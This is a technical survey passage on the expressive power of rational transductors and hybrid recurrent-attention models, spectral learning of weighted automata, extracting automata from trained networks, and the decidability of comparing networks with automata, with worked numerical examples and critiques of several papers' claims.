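Mohri's table of capabilities lists rational transductors as unable to recognise all context-free languages because they lack an unbounded stack. This reason holds if the head has a fixed number of bits, since it is then an ordinary finite automaton. In exact arithmetic, the state's entries can grow with the string and partly replace a stack, as Mohri acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. For example, testing whether the weight is zero is enough to recognise palindromes.

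With attention, the model can also recognise the balanced strings of one kind of bracket, which no zero test over the reals recognises. A head with the state (s_t, 1) stores s_t, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones up to position t. A ReLU network replaces each s_t with max(0, −s_t), and an attention layer averages the results. The string is balanced exactly when this average and the last s_t are both 0. For ")(", the values of s_t are −1 and 0, so the average is 1/2 and the model rejects. Storing s_t takes only about log n bits for a string of length n, and a transformer without such a head can do the same with s_t/t.

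Exact arithmetic may not be enough for rational transductors to recognize every context-free language. Mohri places rational transductors in PNC¹, and every problem in that class can be solved with logarithmic memory. The classical method for context-free languages in general uses memory of order log² n, so a rational transductor for every context-free language would be a major advance over that method.

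### The experiments

Mohri compared rational transductors with transformers on counting, addition and binary evaluation.

| Task | Rational head | Training length | Test length | Rational transductor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s modulo 5 | 8 states, orthogonal | 50 | up to 500 | 100% | falls to about 20% |
| Number of 1s modulo 5 | 8 states, orthogonal | 40 | up to 1,000 | over 99% | falls to about 20% |
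| Adding two numbers | 4 states, stochastic | 10 to 40 digits | up to 1,000 digits | 100% of whole sums | 0% at 100 digits |
| Binary value, scaled to [0, 1] | 12 states, unrestricted | 64 | 64 | squared error 5.9 · 10⁻⁹ | squared error 8.4 · 10⁻² |

In the counting and addition tasks, both models had two layers of width 32, and the rational transductors used no position vectors. Mohri repeated every experiment with five random seeds and found almost no variation.

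The transformers were weak baselines on long strings. They learned a separate vector for each position, so in the second test the vectors beyond position 40 still had their random starting values. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about attention with other position encodings, which Mohri did not test on these tasks. Mohri also did not include a Mamba or DeltaNet baseline. Mohri expects Mamba to solve the same tasks with a suitable initialisation, but a theorem by Grazzi and colleagues shows that Mamba's real diagonal matrices cannot count modulo 5 at fixed precision. None of the experiments tests parity, and 5 is odd, so the results provide no evidence about the third-state repair.

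The rational transductor's result on long strings is more informative, because training evidently found a much more accurate rotation than short strings require. If the head turns its state by 72 degrees at each 1, the read-out is correct as long as the total error stays below 36 degrees. A random 40-bit string has about 20 ones, so the error can be as large as about 1.8 degrees per rotation. A 1,000-bit string has about 500 ones, so the error must stay below about 0.07 degrees per rotation. Mohri traces the few remaining mistakes to 32-bit rounding, and they disappeared when 64-bit numbers were used.

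Mohri proves that errors stay bounded however long the input is, but only for matrices that shrink the state by some factor γ < 1. With γ = 0.99, less than 1 percent of a signal remains after 500 steps, so such a head cannot count. With orthogonal matrices, small errors can add up in proportion to the input's length.

To add two numbers, the head has to track the carry. Reading from the lowest digits, a pair that sums to more than 9 sets the carry, a pair that sums to less than 9 clears it, and a pair that sums to exactly 9 leaves it unchanged. For 47 + 56, the pair 7 and 6 sets the carry, and the pair 4 and 5 passes it on, which gives 103. Two states are enough. If the digits are uniformly random, a pair sums to 9 with probability 1/10, and the longest run of such pairs in 1,000 positions is typically about three, so the test requires many correct steps but hardly any long-range memory.

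The binary-value experiment is the least convincing. Dividing the value of a 64-bit string by 2⁶⁴ puts the string after a binary point, so the first bits matter most. A model that read only the first 12 bits and predicted the midpoint of the remaining range would have a squared error of 5.0 · 10⁻⁹, slightly below the reported error. Success also doesn't require the factor of 2, because a two-state machine can halve a place value at every step and add it at each 1. The transformer and an LSTM did no better than always predicting 1/2. Mohri attributes the transformer's failure to the huge range of place values, but since 12 bits are enough, the difficulty must have been in training.

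Mohri also timed a head with 16 states on a single graphics processor, using strings of 128 to 32,768 symbols. The parallel scan became faster than a step-by-step recurrence at about 512 symbols, and at the longest lengths it was also much faster than attention. These timings cover only the head, however, and a complete rational transductor still contains the attention layers, whose computation grows with the square of the string length.

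### Recurrence between the attention layers

Most hybrid models place recurrent layers between the attention layers instead of beside them. The scans must then run one after another, so Mohri gives the parallel training time as about L log T steps for L layers and T symbols, compared with L + log T for a single head. With 96 layers and 65,536 symbols, that is 1,536 steps for the interleaved design and 112 for the single head. These figures count an attention layer as one step, but if each operation combines only two numbers, the sums inside attention also take about log T steps, and both designs need about L log T.

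In practice, the waiting need not slow training down. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters that repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The model processed text slightly faster in early training than Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, and reached the same score on a standard knowledge test with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Spreading the attention layers evenly worked better than concentrating them in the middle. Greater expressive power may not explain why the model needed fewer tokens, because smaller hybrids without negative eigenvalues improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

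For some tasks, it doesn't matter which kind of layer comes first. Merrill and colleagues define "state-based recall", in which the input gives a list of bits, five pointers into the list and a series of pointer swaps. The model must return the bit that the first pointer refers to after the swaps. A hybrid can track the swaps and then look up the bit, or fetch all five bits and then apply the swaps to them. With numbers of about log n bits, a recurrent network cannot store the list, and a transformer cannot track the swaps unless TC⁰ = NC¹. In their experiments, the hybrid made almost no errors. Without negative eigenvalues, its accuracy fell to 57 percent at 128 swaps.

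A rational transductor can track the swaps first, because they are part of the input. But its recurrence can't process anything attention retrieves. If the input listed only references to swaps in a long table, an interleaved model could look up each swap and apply it in a later recurrent layer. Mohri argues that no other linear state of fixed size can make a transformer more expressive than a rational transductor, but this applies only if the matrices depend directly on the input symbols. In exact arithmetic, a second recurrence that multiplies by the first one's count computes the factorial, which grows too fast for a rational head and a fixed number of transformer layers to compute. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether more than one alternation between recurrence and attention helps under their assumptions.

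### Shorter scratchpads

Language models can also make up for a missing recurrence by writing intermediate symbols, a "scratchpad", before they answer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* measures how much shorter a hybrid's scratchpad can be on the task of returning one requested bit of a string, flipped if the string has an odd number of 1s. For 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the string has three 1s, so the answer is 1.

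A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without a scratchpad. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, the first attention layer finds the requested position, and the second retrieves the bit. The numbers have a fixed precision, but the width of the vectors grows with log N for inputs of length N. With the same precision and width, a model with only a fixed number of attention layers needs a scratchpad whose length grows at least as fast as some power of N. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers fails with a scratchpad of any length if its state is too small to store the string. Neither lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture.

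In this construction, the parity layer's update matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so each bit must appear twice in the input. The two updates together exchange two tiny states, which works only because the arithmetic rounds. In exact arithmetic, a product of two such matrices has no negative eigenvalue, so the state could not alternate. With negative eigenvalues, one symbol per bit would be enough. The recurrent layer reads only the input, so a parity head in a rational transductor could replace it. The result is therefore an argument for combining recurrence with attention, but not for interleaving them.

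### Recurrence does not replace attention

Adding recurrent layers cannot always make up for removing attention layers. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) study a task that applies L functions one after another, where each result determines the next lookup. A transformer with L + 1 attention layers can solve it with modest width and precision. A hybrid with L − 1 attention layers can solve it only if its size grows as a power of the input length n, even with 2^{3L²} recurrent layers after each attention layer. For L = 2, the hybrid has one attention layer and 4,096 recurrent ones, and the lower bound on its size is n^{1/1024}. This bound reaches 2 only when n = 2^{1,024}, so the theorem doesn't rule out small hybrids that solve the task on strings of realistic length.

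Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, prove a much stronger bound for a single attention layer with any number of recurrent layers before it. The input contains the tables of two functions f₁ and f₂ on n values, followed by x, and the model must return f₁(f₂(x)). Attention can look up f₂(x), but the second lookup depends on the result of the first, so the product of width, precision and the number of layers after the attention must grow at least in proportion to √n. The bound also covers a rational transductor with one transformer layer, since its head counts as a recurrent layer before the attention.

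Eitan and colleagues propose letting later layers follow chains of lookups through the keys and values that the attention layer has stored. With m lookups in a chain, one block of fixed width and depth can compose m functions, using numbers of about log n bits. In their experiments with m from 1 to 4, trained models composed up to m functions almost perfectly but did poorly with more than m.

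## Recovering a weighted automaton from data or from a trained network

If we know a function's exact values, we can construct a weighted automaton from the function's Hankel matrix. Measured values contain errors, and even a tiny error usually gives a finite block of the matrix full rank, so the exact construction would return as many states as the block has rows. Spectral learning avoids this by replacing the block with a nearby matrix of lower rank.

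### The spectral algorithm

We choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, both containing the empty string ε, and a number of states r. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Fill the block B with the values f(ps). For each symbol σ, fill a shifted block B_σ with the values f(pσs).
2. Compute the singular value decomposition B = UDVᵀ. The columns of U and V are orthonormal, and the diagonal matrix D holds the singular values in decreasing order. Keep the r largest singular values and the matching columns of U and V. Their product is the closest matrix of rank r to B.
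3. Treating row ε and column ε of B as column vectors, compute

α = Vᵀ · (row ε), M_σ = (D⁻¹UᵀB_σV)ᵀ, β = D⁻¹Uᵀ · (column ε).

Balle and Mohri, in *Spectral Learning of General Weighted Automata via Constrained Matrix Completion*, give equivalent formulas for row vectors. The state vector after a prefix p is approximately Vᵀ times row p, so each of its r entries is approximately a weighted sum of the outputs on the chosen continuations of p. If the data are exact and the block has the full rank r, the recovered automaton computes the function exactly.

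For the binary value, let us use ε, 1 and 11 as both prefixes and suffixes. Suppose that every measurement is right except the value of 11, which comes out as 3.1 instead of 3. The blocks are

B = [0, 1, 3.1 ; 1, 3.1, 7 ; 3.1, 7, 15],
B_0 = [0, 1, 3 ; 2, 5, 11 ; 6, 13, 27],
B_1 = [1, 3.1, 7 ; 3.1, 7, 15 ; 7, 15, 31].

The singular values of B are 18.79, 0.79 and 0.09. Without the error they would be 18.75, 0.75 and 0. Keeping two of them gives, after rounding,

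M_0 = [1.75, 3.78 ; 0.04, 1.17], M_1 = [2.11, −1.53 ; 0.06, 0.76],

with α = (3.19, −0.67) and β = (0.17, 0.85). On 101 this automaton returns 5.11. On strings of zero to five 1s it returns −0.02, 1.06, 3.08, 7.05, 15.00 and 31.06, all within 0.1 of the right values.

The blocks contain no string with more than five 1s in a row, and the automaton becomes steadily less accurate on longer runs. An error of 0.1 in one measurement changed the eigenvalues of M_1 from 2 and 1 to about 2.03 and 0.84, so the output grows slightly too fast. For ten 1s it is 1,096 instead of 1,023. For twenty it is 27 percent too high, and for fifty it is more than twice the right value.

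### Choosing the rank and the strings

Adding an error matrix to B moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the error matrix, which is 0.1 in the example. Noise could therefore have produced the singular value 0.09 but not 0.79, so two states are the right choice. If the value of 11 had come out as 5, the error could have moved a singular value by up to 2. The second singular value would have been 1.97, which noise could also have produced, so we could not have determined the number of states from the table.

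With one state, the automaton returns 2.00 for both 01 and 10, because 1 × 1 matrices commute. With three states, it reproduces every measured value, including the wrong one, and its output on long strings of 1s still grows by a factor of about 2.03 per symbol. If we don't know the size of the noise, we can choose r by testing on data left out of the table, preferably including longer strings.

A bad choice of prefixes and suffixes can hide a state even without noise. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) uses only the first three symbols of each training sequence. The frequencies of pairs fill B, and the frequencies of triples with σ in the middle fill B_σ. This fails for the fair coin and the loaded coin if the first toss always uses the fair one. The strings aa and ba then both have probability 0.265, and ab and bb both have 0.235, so B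 has two equal rows and rank 1. More data would not help, because these probabilities are exact.

Hsu and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that every hidden state can occur at the start, and that the transition matrix and the matrix of symbol probabilities both have full rank. If the first toss is equally likely to use either coin, the singular values of B are 0.55 and 0.03, and the method works.

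Longer prefixes and suffixes can also reveal missing states. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents that each have one hidden topic and draw all their words independently from that topic's distribution. With a vocabulary of K words, single-word prefixes and suffixes can reach full rank for at most K topics, and two-word ones for at most K(K + 1)/2. For a ten-word vocabulary, these limits are 10 and 55.

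### What the guarantees cover

Hsu and colleagues prove that their method needs only polynomially many samples. To bring the total error over all strings of length t below ε, the number of triples must grow with t²/ε² and with

m / (σ_O² · σ_B⁴),

where m is the number of hidden states, σ_O is the smallest singular value of the matrix of symbol probabilities, and σ_B is the m-th singular value of B. (A second term depends on how many symbols are common.) For the two coins with a random start, t = 10 and ε = 0.1, these factors multiply to about 2 · 10¹¹, before an unspecified constant. This is a worst-case figure. The sampling error in B is roughly 1/√N for N triples, so it falls below σ_B after about 1,000 of them.

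Hsu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in predicting the next symbol that does not grow with t, provided that every symbol can accompany every move between hidden states. Each new symbol then carries information about the current hidden state, which corrects earlier errors. Foster, Rodu and Ungar (2012) estimate fewer parameters and give accuracy bounds whose conditions we can check from the data. The sample size they need does not depend on vocabulary size.

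The formulas can give learned probabilities below 0 or above 1. Hsu and colleagues point out that clipping the outputs to this range never increases the total error for strings of a given length, but the clipped values may not add up to 1. We can't always rule out negative outputs in advance, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary weighted automaton ever returns a negative number.

Balle and Mohri consider learning general functions from strings paired with their values. If f is a probability distribution, a string that never appears in a large sample has a probability close to 0, so 0 is a reasonable entry for it. For other functions, an unseen string could have any value, so Balle and Mohri first fill in the missing entries by choosing a table that fits the observed values and has a small norm. Cells that belong to the same string must hold the same value. In the block B above,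 for example, nine cells hold the values of only five strings.

Low rank alone does not always determine a missing value. If the value of 11 were unknown, B would have rank 2 for three choices: 3, about 1.19 and about −4.19. The value of 11111, which is in B_1, rules out the last two.

Balle and Mohri's theorem bounds the expected error on new strings by the error on the sample plus a term that shrinks like ln m / m^{1/3} for m examples. This term is proportional to 1/(σ³ρ), where σ is the smallest singular value that the method keeps and ρ is the gap between σ² and the square of the next singular value. Halving σ while ρ stays fixed multiplies the term by eight. Because errors can grow exponentially with length, the theorem also requires long strings to be very rare. This excludes even distributions in which strings end with a fixed probability at each step.

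Another limitation is that the theorem covers only the version that measures a table's norm by the sum of the squares of its cells. This sum has a separate term for each string, so the best table has 0 in the cells of every unseen string. A penalty on the sum of the singular values, which the theorem does not cover, would favour low rank.

### Extraction from trained networks

A single linear recurrent layer needs no learning algorithm, because the conversion procedure gives its automaton exactly. For other networks, we can fill the table by running the network on any strings we like, so we can enlarge it step by step, as in L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning ordinary finite automata.

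*General semiring conditions for weighted L\* termination* (2026) explains that a weighted version of L\* relies on a teacher that answers membership queries and equivalence queries. In a membership query, the learner asks for the weight of one string. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if not, the teacher returns a string on which the automaton is wrong. A trained network can answer the membership queries, but a separate procedure must search for strings on which the proposed automaton is wrong.

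Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, use the network's internal state to guide this search. They fit a regression that predicts the automaton's state vector from the network's. The search prioritises strings whose predicted state vectors are far from those of earlier strings, and stops extending a string once more than M earlier strings have nearly the same predicted state vector.

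In their main experiment, they trained two-layer LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, on 9,000 strings of at most 20 symbols. They scaled the outputs to lie between 0 and 1. They then extracted automata from the LSTMs and compared the regression with a plain search that tries strings in order of length.

| Search | Mean squared error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.5 · 10⁻⁴ | 6,625 seconds |
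| Regression, M = 5 | 4.4 · 10⁻⁴ | 6,394 seconds |
| Plain, window of 500 strings | 15.9 · 10⁻⁴ | 1,778 seconds |
| Plain, window of 5,000 strings | 4.2 · 10⁻⁴ | 6,549 seconds |

An error of 4.4 · 10⁻⁴ means that the automaton and the network typically differ by about 0.02. On these uniformly drawn strings, the regression was no better than a plain search that took equally long. When the training strings excluded certain patterns, the regression with M = 2 was the most accurate method overall. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a broader search wastes time on strings for which the network never learned sensible outputs.

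The extracted automata were larger than the originals. When the originals had 20 states and an alphabet of 15 symbols, the extracted automata averaged 38.2 states. They ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor.

Okudono and colleagues also trained a network on a function that no weighted automaton computes. The function returns 0 if the brackets in a string are unbalanced and 1 − 2^{−N} if they are balanced, where N is the greatest nesting depth. Consider the block of its Hankel matrix with rows indexed by strings of i opening brackets and columns by strings of j closing brackets. The nonzero entries are exactly those with i = j ≥ 1, so the rank is infinite. With M = 5, the extracted automaton handled brackets of depth one, and with M = 15 it handled depth two. A more thorough search reached greater depths, but each automaton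 still had a depth limit.

Li and colleagues apply the spectral method to linear second-order networks whose inputs are continuous vectors. The output is linear in each input vector, so regression on continuous sequences can estimate the Hankel blocks that an automaton on symbols would have. The usual linear algebra then recovers the network's weights from these blocks, and they prove that the estimates converge to the right function. In their simulations, further training by gradient descent sometimes improved the estimates considerably.

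Recent work extends both approaches. *Data-driven Supervisory Control under Attacks via Spectral Learning* (2025) models an unknown attacker on a control system as a finite-state transducer and finds a transition matrix for each letter using singular value decompositions of Hankel matrices from sample attacks. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) uses a constraint solver for query learning over general semirings, where the spectral method's linear algebra is not available.

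### From a one-layer transformer to an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* combines its conversion of one-layer transformers with a statistical test. The conversion first writes attention as a recurrence that depends on the query at the last position. A recurrent network reading from left to right would therefore need a separate copy of the state for each possible last symbol, or 50,000 copies for a vocabulary of 50,000. However, the conversion does not need the recurrence, because the spectral step uses only the transformer's outputs.

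The spectral step uses all strings of up to a chosen length θ as prefixes and suffixes. For a binary alphabet, the table has about 4 million entries when θ = 10, which is easy to handle, but about 4 trillion when θ = 20.

The paper states that the automaton is exact on all strings of up to θ symbols if the table has rank r. This also requires that the shifted blocks not add to the rank. Suppose the outputs on ε, a, aa and aaa are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and let θ = 1. Then B = [1, 1 ; 1, 1] has rank 1, but B_a = [1, 1 ; 1, 0] has rank 2. The algorithm returns a one-state automaton with M_a = 3/4, which gives 0.75 for the string a instead of 1. The paper's bound for approximate recovery makes the error proportional to the distance between B and its rank-r approximation. That distance is 0 here, so the example contradicts this bound too.

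The paper assumes that, for strings longer than θ, the automaton's outputs are negligible whenever the target distribution's probabilities are, but nothing in the construction ensures this. The noisy binary-value automaton shows how quickly a learned automaton can become inaccurate on strings outside its table. The conversion therefore supports claims only about strings up to the chosen length, and only if the missing condition holds.

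### What the identity test certifies

The second part of the paper compares a known distribution Q, given by a weighted automaton, with an unknown distribution P that we can sample from, such as a language model's distribution over texts. The distance between them is the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all strings w. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a length θ such that Q gives strings longer than θ a total probability below ε/3.
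2. Draw samples from P. The required number grows nearly in proportion to the number k of strings with at most θ symbols.
3. Reject if more than ε/3 of the samples are longer than θ.
4. Otherwise, run a standard test on the strings of up to θ symbols, which accepts with high probability if their distance is at most ε/3 and rejects if it is at least ε.

The four steps guarantee less than the paper claims. It says the test accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above ε, but no finite sample can separate distances just below ε from those just above it. If the test accepts, the short strings contribute less than ε to the distance and the long strings can add about ε/3 from each distribution, so acceptance supports a distance below about 5ε/3. A rejection does not show that the distance exceeds ε, because the standard test may give either answer for distances between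 ε/3 and ε.

The paper's formula for θ also fails when strings tend to be long. For a one-state automaton that stops with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise continues, the formula gives θ = 1 when ε = 0.3, but about 98 percent of the strings are longer than that. The right choice is θ = 229. With two symbols instead of one, k would then be about 10⁶⁹, so nobody could draw enough samples.

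Even a correct acceptance gives little information about rare strings. Suppose a model behaves exactly like Q except that, with probability 0.01, it produces a forbidden text instead. Its distance from Q is then at most 0.02, so a test with ε = 0.1 could easily accept it. Showing that a safety property holds for every output therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

### How hard it is to compare a network with an automaton

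Sampling would be less important if we could compare the two functions directly. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent language models with ReLU units compute the same function. In the proof, one network simulates an arbitrary computer program while it reads a string of a's. As long as the program runs, the network assigns probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string, so the string of n a's has probability 2^{−(n+1)}. If the program halts, the probabilities change. A one-state weighted automaton can compute the unchanged probabilities for every n, so deciding whether the network and this automaton compute the same function would solve the halting problem. Marzouk and de la Higuera use the same argument for their undecidability result.

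An easier problem is to check agreement only on strings of up to m symbols. This is always possible, but it can take exponential time in the number of digits of m. The proof uses a one-letter alphabet, so there are only m + 1 strings to check, and the difficulty is that m can be enormous.

If the network and the automaton both define probability distributions, an algorithm can decide whether they assign some string probabilities that differ by more than a given c. It lists strings until their total probability exceeds 1 − c under each model. Every remaining string then has a probability below c under both, so its two probabilities differ by less than c. But Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network's probabilities add up to 1. Even when they do, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of its most probable string, so the search may have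 to reach very long strings.

This question is NP-hard when the length of the strings is limited. Marzouk and de la Higuera encode a logical formula in a probabilistic automaton and compare the automaton with a network that ignores its input and gives the same next-symbol probabilities at every step. A one-state automaton computes the same function as this network, so the problem is NP-hard even for two weighted automata, although testing them for exact equality takes polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard when the network's numbers are stored in a few bits.

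Exact equality is much easier to test for a single linear recurrent layer with rational weights and a finite input alphabet, because we can convert the layer into a weighted automaton and run the polynomial-time equivalence test.
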